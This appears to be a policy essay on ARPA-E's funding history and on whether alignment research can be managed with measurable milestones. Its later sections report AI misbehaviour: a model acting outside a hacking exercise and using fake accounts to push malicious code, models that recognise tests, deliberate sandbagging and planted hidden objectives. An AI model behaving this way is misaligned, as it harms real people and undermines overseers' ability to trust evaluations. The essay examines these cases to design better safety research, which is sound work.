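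President Trump's fiscal 2018 budget was the first to propose abolishing ARPA-E. Ambrose (2017) describes the proposal as a plan to terminate a $306 million agency, while Inside Climate News describes it as a 93 percent cut. Both can be right if the remaining $21 million or so was meant to pay for closing the agency. Trump proposed elimination again in the next three budgets, and Congress raised ARPA-E's funding each time. Republicans controlled both houses for the first two of those increases, so the opposition to his proposals didn't come only from Democrats.

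| Fiscal year | Budget the year before | White House request | What Congress appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $306 million | Elimination | $353 million |
| 2019 | $353 million | Elimination | $366 million |
| 2020 | $366 million | Elimination | $425 million |
| 2021 | $425 million | Elimination | $427 million |
| 2026 | $460 million | $200 million | $350 million |
| 2027 | $350 million | $200 million | Undecided in mid-November 2026 |

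*Federal Energy RD&D* (Cunliff and Nguyen, 2021) gives ARPA-E's appropriations for 2018 to 2021. The Biden administration asked for $500 million for fiscal 2022 to expand the agency.

In Trump's second term, the White House asked Congress to shrink ARPA-E rather than abolish it. For fiscal 2026, the Senate's bill had $414 million for the agency and the House's had $350 million, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The final act used the House figure. Noll, Ross and colleagues (2026) report that the act was part of a package that passed the Senate with 82 votes. Probably few senators based their vote on ARPA-E.

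For fiscal 2027 the House Appropriations Committee approved $300 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began. If the House figure is enacted, ARPA-E will have lost 35 percent of its budget in two years.

Asking for a cut has therefore worked better than asking for abolition. One possible reason is that legislators can compromise on a request for $200 million. The $350 million for fiscal 2026 was close to the midpoint between that request and the previous budget. But two budgets are too few to establish this, and the politics of federal spending had also changed since 2017.

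Money that Congress appropriates may also not reach researchers. Grist reports that Trump tried in his first term to withhold funds Congress had appropriated for ARPA-E. *DOE's 2025 in Review* (Kizer, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the Department of Energy's science and energy innovation offices committed only about 2 percent of their roughly $80 billion in available funds in 2025.

### The critics' case and the replies

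In 2017 the Trump administration argued that the "private sector is better positioned to advance disruptive energy research and development". On this view, investors will fund good ideas, so public money either replaces theirs or goes to ideas they were right to reject.

The administration has since given a different reason. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) and *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* both explain the cut only as reducing ARPA-E to "a fiscally responsible level". Both also say that the agency has "demonstrated the efficacy of its model" and works where industry is unlikely to invest by itself. This gives up most of the 2017 argument and leaves a disagreement about how much to spend.

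The evidence on private investment is mixed. GAO's 2012 interviews suggested most of ARPA-E's early projects would have struggled to find private money. A later study by Goldstein and colleagues, described by Physics Today, compared 25 startups from ARPA-E's first group of awards with 1,262 other clean-energy startups of the same age. ARPA-E's startups did better in business than those it had rejected, but no better than those that had never applied. They obtained patents at about twice the rate of the others.

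A critic could point out that companies that never applied did just as well as those with awards, while a defender could respond that rejected applicants did worse. Neither comparison isolates the effect of an award, since companies that didn't apply may have had ideas that were easier to finance, and ARPA-E may have rejected the weaker companies. The second problem also affects the National Academies' 2026 finding that companies with awards went on to get more patents and funding than unsuccessful applicants.

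Another common objection is that the government shouldn't pick winners. Officials aren't risking their own money, and they may favor a company for political reasons or misjudge the market. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *ARPA-E Funding Certainty Matters* gives the usual reply, that a program director funds several approaches to a problem and so has more "shots on goal". This is a good answer for a program like BEEST, which funded ten teams with very different batteries.

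That answer is weaker for SCALEUP, which ARPA-E started in 2019 to help its earlier projects reach commercial scale. By January 2021 it had given ten projects $70 million, in awards of up to $19.9 million. These are large bets on particular companies, at a stage when one might expect private investors to take over. The National Academies' 2026 committee replied that such companies have few other sources of money, and recommended raising SCALEUP's budget from about $40 million a year to $120 million. It wanted Congress to add the increase to the agency's overall budget. Otherwise, a $120 million SCALEUP would take 39 percent of ARPA-E's fiscal 2026 project funding.

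Critics also say that ARPA-E duplicates other offices. GAO's 2022 audit found that ARPA-E checked for overlap and removed it in the program where reviewers had raised the problem. But Goldstein and colleagues found no significant difference in business success between ARPA-E's startups and those funded by the department's renewable energy office. Someone who cared only about creating companies could reasonably ask why the department needs both, although the difference in patents suggests the two funded different kinds of work.

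ARPA-E also has defenders on the right. C3 Solutions, a conservative energy group, argued for the agency's high-risk research in *ARPA-E* (2026).

### Counting successes

ARPA-E's supporters mostly defend it by citing the combined results of its projects. According to AAU, by March 2026 these projects had led to 173 companies, 1,240 patents, 468 technology licenses and nearly $15.2 billion in private investment, more than three times what the agency had spent.

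These totals are weak evidence of how often projects fail. An earlier statement published by AAU attributed nearly $15 billion of private investment to 258 projects, about 15 percent of the 1,700 that ARPA-E had funded. The other 85 percent weren't all failures, since some were recent and others were university research that never needed investors. But a reader who sees only the total could easily think success was much more common.

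Private investment also reflects investors' expectation that a company will succeed, and the money stays in the total if the company later closes. AAU's list includes 36 "exits", meaning companies that went public, merged or were bought. Yet David Danielson, who ran BEEST and later became an energy investor, told Physics Today that an acquisition is more often than not a sign of failure, because startups that give up can usually sell their technology, but for much less than they spent on it.

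Danielson preferred to count companies worth at least $1 billion. In 2020 he named three that came from ARPA-E projects and compared their combined value, about $8.5 billion, with the $3.3 billion the agency had spent. He called this loosely equivalent to a 19 percent annual return for taxpayers. The comparison is very loose, because taxpayers don't own the companies, private investors paid for much of their growth, and one valuation was for a stock market listing that hadn't happened yet. Danielson's firm had also invested in that company. Still, counting rare large successes fits the agency's purpose better than counting patents. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee that proposed ARPA-E, dismissed patents as a measure because some organisations file four or five where one would do.

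ARPA-E's defenders disagree about what the agency is for. Its first director, Arun Majumdar, responded to the startup study by saying "ARPA–E's job is not to create businesses". That is consistent with the agency's legal mission, but hard to reconcile with a defence that emphasises the number of new companies.

Failed projects get much less publicity than successful ones. In 2017 the National Academies' committee asked ARPA-E to compile lessons from all its projects, including terminated ones, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*. In 2026 the successor committee still thought ARPA-E should do more to share what it had learned from projects that missed their milestones.

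ARPA-E has a reason to be reluctant to publish its failures, since a list of them would help anyone who wanted to abolish the agency. But if it doesn't publish them, another battery team could waste a year on a material that ARPA-E has already paid someone to rule out. The agency could reduce the political risk by reporting results for whole programs. If it announced that two of ten teams had met their final target, and explained what had stopped the other eight, readers would see the failures as part of a plan that also produced two successes.

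### Why there has been no Solyndra

No single failed ARPA-E project seems to have become a national political issue. The usual comparison is Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011 after another part of the Department of Energy guaranteed its $535 million loan. Republicans in Congress investigated for months, and the company's name became shorthand for wasted energy spending. The episode made officials elsewhere in the department wary of taking visible risks.

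The Solyndra guarantee was larger than ARPA-E's budget in any year in the table above and about 200 times the agency's average award, so an opponent would have to add up many failed ARPA-E projects to reach the same loss. Solyndra also closed a factory and laid off its workers, while a laboratory that can't get an electrode to last may publish a paper and move on.

Beacon Power, the bankrupt flywheel company, came closest to becoming a reason to abolish ARPA-E, but the questions about it at the 2012 hearing were mainly about duplicate funding. Envia's battery led to lawsuits and bad press but did not become a reason for abolition.

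A more recent failure is Natron Energy, which ARPA-E awarded $19.9 million under SCALEUP in 2020 for sodium-ion batteries. In 2024 the company announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina, but it couldn't find investors and shut down in 2025. Grist blamed Trump's reelection for reducing private interest in electric vehicles, and treated the closure as an example of damage to the industry rather than of a bad choice by ARPA-E. The award was one of the agency's largest, but it was less than 4 percent of the Solyndra guarantee. As SCALEUP grows, however, a failure that people outside the field notice becomes more likely.

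### Paying for the whole project in advance

Because ARPA-E is under threat of abolition, it needs to set aside a project's full funding at the start. DARPA doesn't need to do this, since it can be fairly sure of having a budget next year.

Suppose an agency receives $300 million a year and each project costs $1 million a year for three years. Whether the agency funds each project in full at the start or pays in yearly instalments, it will eventually have 300 running and can start 100 new ones each year. If Congress then abolishes the agency, teams funded in full already have enough money set aside to finish, provided that someone remains to administer the awards, but if the agency was paying in instalments, all 300 projects stop.

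If ARPA-E commits a project's full funding at the start, it can't spend the third year's money on a better idea that arrives before then, unless the program director ends the project and recovers the money. Paying in stages, as ARPA-E does in its nuclear fuel program HORNIG, avoids this problem but exposes teams to budget cuts.

Full funding protects current projects, so any budget cut falls on future ones. For fiscal 2022, when the White House wanted to expand the agency, ARPA-E planned 15 new calls for proposals. Under the fiscal 2027 request, it would issue an OPEN call and at most two new focused ones. With about 15 program directors and two focused programs a year, each director would launch one only every seven or eight years, much longer than the three to five years they usually stay.

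Even that plan looks tight. The request includes $160 million for projects, but an OPEN round as large as the one planned for 2024 would cost $150 million, and SCALEUP at its recent level would cost another $40 million. The agency would be $30 million short before starting any focused programs.

Administration costs $40 million a year at every budget level the department has proposed. That was 9 percent of ARPA-E's budget in fiscal 2025 and would be 20 percent under the latest request. The money pays for the staff who make active management possible, so cutting it in proportion to the total budget would leave fewer people to oversee the projects already running.

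The Bipartisan Policy Center argued that doubts about the agency's future harm it even when its funding holds steady, partly by making it harder to recruit. This is plausible, since few people would leave a good job for an agency that might soon close. Cunliff and Nguyen recommended a trust fund for ARPA-E, paid for from oil and gas production on federal land. The fund would make the agency's income steadier, but it would also make it easier for ARPA-E to survive poor results.

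### Whether the pressure has made ARPA-E cautious

Some observers think pressure for results makes ARPA-E choose safer projects. OurEnergyPolicy's *Can Additional Funding Boost ARPA-E’s Tolerance for Risk?* (2016) reported this view a year before the first proposal to abolish the agency, and noted that ARPA-E had funded only 2 percent of applications in 2015.

The 2 percent figure is poor evidence of how much risk ARPA-E takes, partly because the agency ran one of its heavily oversubscribed OPEN calls that year. An agency that funds 2 percent of ideas could just as easily be choosing the most daring as the safest. Pradeep Khosla, who chaired the National Academies' 2017 committee, thought ARPA-E was taking enough risk.

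A better test would compare projects chosen before and after 2017. If the threat of abolition made program directors cautious, they should have overridden reviewers less often, chosen technologies closer to the market and missed fewer final targets. The detailed records that researchers have analysed stop in 2015, too early for this comparison.

The limited evidence since then is mixed on whether ARPA-E has become more cautious. SCALEUP moved some money towards technologies that had already worked on a small scale, and the shift towards late-career program directors may also have encouraged caution. But ARPA-E also offered money for cold fusion research in 2022, which a cautious agency would be unlikely to do. In its budget documents, the share of spending classed as development rather than applied research fell from half in fiscal 2024 to a quarter in fiscal 2025. Such round figures may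 be accounting estimates, but they don't suggest a move towards the market.

Politics has had a clearer effect on what ARPA-E studies. The fiscal 2027 request refocuses it on subjects such as AI, fusion fuels and critical minerals, and no longer gives priority to reducing emissions, according to ASME's *President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*. Fusion is at least as risky as batteries, so an agency can follow the administration's preferences without becoming more cautious. But program directors lose some freedom to choose a problem, which is the first decision they make.

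### The award cancellations of 2025

Kizer and colleagues counted publicly confirmed decisions and found that the Department of Energy cancelled 345 awards worth $11.08 billion in the year to January 20, 2026, and selected only 30 new ones. Some of the cancelled awards were ARPA-E's. On October 2, 2025, the department announced that it was terminating 321 awards worth about $7.6 billion. It listed ARPA-E among the offices that had issued them but did not say how many came from each.

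The department said the projects did not adequately advance the nation's energy needs, were not economically viable and would not give taxpayers a positive return. None of these grounds depends on missing a milestone, so a team with a green rating could still lose its award because officials no longer wanted the technology. Economic viability is an odd test for ARPA-E, which exists to fund work too uncertain for private investors. Full funding at the start doesn't protect a team if the department ends the award.

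In January 2026 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled against the department in a case brought by the city of St. Paul and several nonprofits. He found that the department had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by choosing which awards to cancel according to how the recipients' states had voted. The ruling covered only seven awards, all held by the groups that had sued.

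In the fiscal 2026 appropriations act that month, Congress responded more broadly by barring the department from terminating an award on the grounds that it "no longer effectuates program goals or agency priorities". ARPA-E can still end a project for technical reasons.

Some ARPA-E awards allow termination over any missed milestone, so an official who wanted to end a project for political reasons could cite a missed milestone instead. The best protection is a consistent record of how the agency treats similar misses, which would make unusually harsh treatment easier to spot.

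## Whether alignment research can be given milestones

An ARPA-E program director can defend stopping a battery project by showing that the team missed a numerical target it had agreed to. Alignment research has few such targets, and a funder that wants to manage it the way ARPA-E manages battery projects would have to find more.

Azoulay and colleagues give three conditions for using the ARPA model. A field needs a mission with "quantifiable goals and sub-goals with trackable progress metrics". Its technology should exist but be largely unexplored, with plenty of room to improve. Good ideas in the field should also face an obstacle that keeps them from reaching users unaided, such as the cost of full-scale demonstrations in energy.

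They doubt that the BRAIN Initiative, an NIH program meant to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, meets the first condition, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. They also exclude most basic research, because its sub-goals are hard to define.

Alignment research meets the other two conditions fairly well. It is a young field, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, and good ideas spread slowly. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies find it socially and legally very hard to share detailed information privately with competitors, so a method that works at one company may stay there. However, companies have commercial reasons to solve some alignment problems themselves, such as models that cheat on coding tasks, so a funder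 would have to look for the problems they neglect.

The first condition is harder to meet. "Make AI systems do what people intend" seems closer to the broad goal of the BRAIN Initiative than to a numerical target such as $100 per kilowatt-hour. But ARPA-E has no single measure of a transformed energy system either. Its program directors choose narrower problems that they can measure, and an alignment funder could try the same.

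Alignment researchers also have easier experimental access to what they study than neuroscientists do. Carlsmith points out that limited access to the brain slows progress in neuroscience. A researcher with full access to an AI model can copy it, record its internal activity, train a fault into it and repeat the same experiment many times. Even if the field as a whole fails Azoulay and colleagues' test, particular programs within it might pass.

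### No agreed quantity to improve

Alignment researchers have no agreed measure comparable to the kilowatt-hour in battery research. They don't even agree on whether current models are aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called most current language models "pretty well aligned". A few months later, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argued that AI systems were improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check.

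The models had changed between the two essays, but the essays also stress different things. Hubinger compared the values a model might reach on reflection with those of a typical person, while Redwood complained about misleading descriptions of work. A model could do well by one standard and badly by the other, and there is no accepted way to combine them into a single score.

The behavior that matters most is also hard to measure in practice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains that nobody can safely put an advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers have to use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models with deliberately induced faults, and probes for warning signs inside a model. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the behavior they care about. The paper counts this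 among the tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

AI companies accept that they need better measures of alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) states, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." OpenAI uses fixed tests for known problems, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behavior. A program director could base a milestone on any of these, but would have to justify the choice.

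### Scores that rise with general capability

A team can also raise its score on some safety benchmarks without doing any useful safety research, just by training a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues showed this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined the results of many language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a general capability score, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

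A milestone can separate a method's effect from gains in general capability by comparing models of similar capability. Suppose a team's model improves from 60 to 75 on an honesty test while its general capability also rises. If other models at the new level of capability typically score 73, the team can credit its method with only about two of the 15 points. A milestone set at a score of 75 would have rewarded the team mostly for using a more capable model.

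By 2026 researchers had other reasons to distrust the scores. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply teaches models to do well on alignment benchmarks. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a nearly 200-person meeting run by the research group FAR.AI, describes benchmarks on which models had already overtaken the expert graders, and tests that give models only a fraction of the computing power they have in real use.

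More capable models don't always behave better. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that models built to work for long periods can solve harder problems, but their persistence also gives them more opportunities to do something unwanted. A benchmark of short tasks could miss such behavior.

### Models that can recognise a test

Unlike a battery, an AI model might perform better because someone is testing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's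 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

In one sense, this measures alignment. Nine out of 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. A program director could ask a team to bring that rate below, say, 5 percent.

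A lower rate would be hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognized that they were being tested. If they behaved better because they recognized the test, the improvement might disappear in real use.

A numerical target could make this worse. A team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes may, even without intending to, select for the ability to recognise the test. The program director would see only a falling rate of bad behavior.

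### Results that may not hold for stronger models

ARPA-E's battery targets sometimes went out of date because ordinary batteries improved faster than expected, but the measurements of the new batteries remained valid. In alignment, a method that works on this year's model may fail on next year's, and funders worry more about next year's model. Hubinger, for example, viewed current models favorably but remained very worried about future ones.

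OpenAI had a small version of this problem in 2026 with the internal model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model did unwanted things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. The company suspended access and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in use. This is some of the better evidence that a proxy measure can be useful, although OpenAI could write the tests only after the failures had happened.

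The usual 36-month ARPA-E project is long by the standards of AI. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently limit the risk even over a few months, because AI systems that speed up AI research might suddenly become much more capable. If a team spent three years perfecting a method for checking one model, that model could be obsolete by the time they finished.

One partial answer is to hold back a stronger model for testing. A team could develop its method on three models of increasing capability, predict in writing how well it will work on the stronger fourth, and then test the prediction. Success would be better evidence than another good result on the first three, but it would cover only one step up in capability. The milestone could also require the team to repeat the test on a new model each year, at the funder's expense.

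### What METR's review could establish

The best recent indication of how well anyone can measure alignment is a review by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR assessed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

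METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods in it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

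A low risk rating is a poor milestone for alignment research if the risk is low mainly because models are not yet capable enough to do much damage. Evidence about what a model can't do becomes less useful as models improve. Overall risk could stay low during a useless research program, or rise during a very good one because the models became more capable.

Anthropic's argument also depends on judgements that are hard to quantify. The report claims that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It gives four lines of evidence, but says that each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if the same mistake could affect all of them. For instance, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could distort the results of several kinds of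 assessment.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it included no new experiments. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions during that process.

An earlier review also relied on judgement. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and based its agreement partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Those weeks are some evidence against common problems, but the model could still have a rare and serious fault.

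### Research with answers that someone can check

Some alignment problems have a known answer, usually because a researcher put it there. In a blind audit, one group trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

Anthropic's best-known study of this kind is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They gave a model documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, which companies use to score AI answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others that were left out of this training, which suggested it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

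Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the hidden goal after examining the model's training data, searching its internal activity for revealing concepts, and trying to provoke behavior that would expose the goal. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data or the model's internal workings, did not find the goal.

This exercise would appeal to a program director because the organisers knew the right answer, so they could tell whether a team had found the hidden goal. But this was one model with one fault, and three successes out of four is too small a sample to estimate how reliable the methods are. The result also suggests that a milestone should specify what access the auditors get, because that may matter as much as their skill.

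Audits become harder when the people planting the fault try to defeat the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform deliberately on certain tests, and another team could not reliably distinguish them from normal models. A funder that wanted a demanding milestone could pay a separate team to hide the faults.

Another approach is to have a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Carlsmith lists this among the parts of alignment research where progress can take the form of a rising number. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much of the gap between the two models this kind of supervision could close:

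share of gap recovered = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right, and the strong model gets 90 percent when it learns from correct answers. If the strong model learns only from the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and gets 78 percent, it has recovered 18 points of the 30-point gap, or 60 percent. A program director could ask for 80 percent of the gap by month 18. But measuring this requires correct answers, and the method is meant for problems where nobody has them.

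Researchers can also measure how well they predict a model's behavior before its release. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that a method OpenAI published in June 2026 had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The method used about 1.3 million conversations to simulate a model's deployment. If OpenAI predicted 10 instances of some behavior per million messages, an error of that size would mean the true number was about 7 or 15. A milestone could require a smaller error on a model that the team had never seen.

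However, the method could not measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Behavior at that rate would still occur 5,000 times a day on a service that handled a billion messages a day. This kind of forecast doesn't help much with the rarest and most harmful behavior.

Mathematical proof gives the clearest milestones. A team might set out to prove that a piece of software never lets an AI model open a network connection, and a proof-checking program would accept or reject the proof, which would settle whether the team had met its target. But a team can prove only properties it can define mathematically, and there is no accepted mathematical definition of "the model doesn't mislead its user". And a proof that software blocks internet access would not have prevented the Mythos 5 incident, because AISI had switched the access on.

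### A worked milestone: 20 models, ten with faults

A program director who wanted to fund better auditing methods might write this milestone: "By month 18, the team will examine 20 models, ten of which have a planted fault. It must identify at least eight of the ten, with at most two false alarms."

A team that tossed a coin for each model would have a 5.5 percent chance (56/1,024) of finding at least eight of the ten faulty ones, and the same chance of raising no more than two false alarms among the ten sound ones. Its chance of doing both would be 0.055 × 0.055, or about 0.3 percent.

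The organisers should keep the number of faulty models secret. A team that knew there were ten could pick ten at random and pass about 1.2 percent of the time, nearly four times as often as a team guessing without that knowledge. The organisers should also allow only one attempt at each set of models, since every retry is another chance to pass by luck.

A milestone that is hard to pass by luck can still treat a good method unfairly. The table gives the chance of passing for methods of different quality, assuming that the result for each model is independent:

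| Chance of spotting a faulty model | Chance of a false alarm on a sound model | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 20% | 11% |
| 80% | 10% | 63% |
| 90% | 10% | 86% |
| 95% | 5% | 98% |

A method that really finds 80 percent of faults would fail the test more than a third of the time. If the program director would accept such a method, stopping the project after one failure would be a mistake, and a serious one if good methods are rare. Lowering the standard to seven faults and three false alarms would let that method pass 87 percent of the time, but guessing would then pass about 3 percent of the time. Testing more models would also reduce these errors, but it costs more.

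The organisers should also retrain the ten sound models, on a similar amount of harmless data. If they retrained only the faulty ones, a team could pass by detecting the retraining, without learning anything about faults.

Even passing the test would leave much uncertain. The organisers can plant only faults they have thought of, and those may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally in training. Half the models in the test are faulty, whereas a real auditor might face a much lower rate. If one model in 100 had the fault, a method with 80 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms would flag about 107 out of 1,000 models, of which only eight would be faulty.

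A real auditor may also lack a version of the model known to be sound. *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes research by Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues on "activation oracles", language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. They tested seven variants of planted quirk and found that the oracles did significantly worse without a safe base model to build on. This was a worst case, in which the models already showed their quirks fully. They left open the possibility that an oracle built from an early version of a model could audit a later one. A milestone that gave every team a sound copy of the model could make a tool look much more useful than it would be in practice.

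Finally, a pass on today's models doesn't establish that the method would work on a more capable model, particularly one that could recognise the audit and hide its fault.

### Ideas that nobody can test yet

Some alignment research cannot be tested by experiment. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. The easiest to evaluate is work where a number goes up or down. Much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which researchers interpret experiments and use them to make new predictions. The rest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include identifying new ways AI could go wrong, clarifying what it means for a system to have goals, and making an overall argument that a system is safe.

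Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging ordinary science but a much weaker one with conceptual work, where experts can disagree for decades. This is a serious problem for anyone writing milestones. Whether a team has met the milestone "Produce a convincing theory of AI goals by month 12" depends entirely on whom the theory has to convince. "Publish three papers" is easy to check but would reward a team even if everyone ignored the papers.

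Research that can't be given milestones at first can become measurable later. In 2018 researchers proposed having two AI systems debate each other so that a human judge could evaluate answers too difficult to check directly. The idea was mainly theoretical then, but more capable models later made it possible to run experiments on debate and similar proposals. A funder that insisted on measurable progress in 2018 might have turned this work down.

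The distinction is also less clear than it seems. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that Carlsmith underestimates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. The disputed Mythos 5 results support this. Counting the bad runs was easy, but the count is of little use without a good idea of what "awareness of a test" means and how it would affect behavior.

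For some conceptual projects, a reasonable milestone is to make the idea testable. A team might have a year to turn a theory about hidden goals into two predictions that a rival theory would not make, and to design an experiment that a separate team could run. This milestone wouldn't suit every good idea. Work that can't reach that stage within a few years looks a lot like the basic research that Azoulay and colleagues consider unsuitable for the ARPA model, and it probably needs longer-term funding.

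### Milestones for learning

A milestone can be a question to answer instead of a performance target. For example, a team might have to decide between two explanations by month nine. The team succeeds if its evidence settles the question, whichever explanation turns out to be right.

The disagreement between Anthropic and AISI would make a good example. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 either because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. A team could run the same exercise in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one from which it has removed as many signs of testing as possible. It would write down in advance what each result would mean:

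| Rate of bad behavior when the signs are removed | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Stays about as low as in the obvious test | Favors better training |
| Rises to about the level of Mythos 5 | Favors awareness of the test |
| Rises part of the way | Both may contribute, and the team must estimate how much |

Suppose a newer model misbehaves in 2 percent of runs in the obvious test. If awareness explained the whole improvement, the rate would rise to about 21 percent when the team removed the signs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, the team would need about 43 runs of each version, which is the number in AISI's original evaluation. If the rate rose only to 10 percent, the team would need about 140 runs of each. The program director can use figures like these to check, before the work begins, whether the budget covers enough runs to answer the question.

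The team would also have to show that the disguise had worked. A model might still recognise the exercise as a test, so a low rate in both versions would not prove that training had improved. The team could look for references to testing in the model's written reasoning, or for signs of recognition in its internal activity. It would also need to check that the disguised version was as difficult as the original. If the team couldn't establish both by month nine, it would have missed the milestone, even if the model had behaved perfectly.

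The main advantage of learning milestones is that they give a team less reason to make a model look good, because a surprising result counts as much as a welcome one. They should also reduce the pressure, described in Manso's theory, to choose a safe approach that will pass the next review. Cotra similarly wants outside investigations of AI risk to produce evidence about important hypotheses and publish as much of it as possible, instead of verifying companies' broad claims of safety.

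But learning milestones are easy to weaken. A team could choose a question whose answer it already knows, or one whose answer makes no difference. The program director should ask what the project would do differently under each answer, and reject the question if the plans are the same. Someone also has to decide whether the evidence settles the question, which is harder than measuring a battery's performance. An auditor could at least check that the team wrote its predictions before it saw the data.

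Performance targets are better than learning milestones once researchers have good reason to trust the measure. A company choosing between two auditing tools needs to know how many faults each one finds, not just why both fail. A program with only learning milestones could spend years explaining failures without producing anything that works.

A project can use both in sequence. For the 20-model audit, the team might have until month nine to establish whether its tool responds to faults or only to signs of retraining. If it responds to faults, the team would proceed to the full test at month 18. If it responds only to signs of retraining, the program director would know nine months early that a pass would mean very little, and could change the tool or the test before paying for all 20 models.

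## Selecting, redirecting and stopping alignment projects

Funders of alignment research differ in how much they leave to one person's judgement. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its program directors much the same powers as ARPA-E's. The UK AI Security Institute relies on panels. Coefficient Giving, a private American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, lets individual grantmakers make most decisions with one colleague's approval.

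### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Its first program director, David Dalrymple, wanted to keep a powerful AI system inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems, such as one for balancing an electricity grid. Each narrower system would have a mathematical guarantee that it was safe for its purpose. One part of the program would build the mathematical tools, another would develop AI that could use them, and a third would test the results in industry.

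ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit for the AI development. It paid a few teams to spend three and a half months on proposals, then opened the competition to everyone in June 2025. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for 30 to 50 pages and pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders. It encouraged applicants to list many research directions, since they would want to drop most of them later.

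ARIA also asked applicants to propose measures of progress, test existing tools on them, and forecast how each measure would change over two years, given both their own work and general improvements in AI. Other funders could easily ask for the same forecast, which makes a team state in advance how much improvement it expects from general AI progress alone.

ARIA then ended the competition because of general improvements in AI. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably select nobody, because ordinary AI models would soon have many of the abilities the nonprofit was meant to develop. The evidence was that the last four or five leading models had all done better than expected, including in METR's tests. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls that the agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we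 just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised that stopping was an option. The chief executive agreed on a call soon afterwards.

ARIA stopped when doing so would cost it the least, before it had committed the £18 million. No team had missed a milestone. The applicants bore the loss, since some had presumably written most of a long proposal and lined up outside money. ARIA could have reduced that loss by stating in the call what would make it cancel.

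The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of industry trials, although it promised on its *Safeguarded AI* page that existing projects would run to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director. Ammann's new plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a second reason for the change: countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematical safeguards. The program now concentrates on using AI to write software that comes with proofs of its security.

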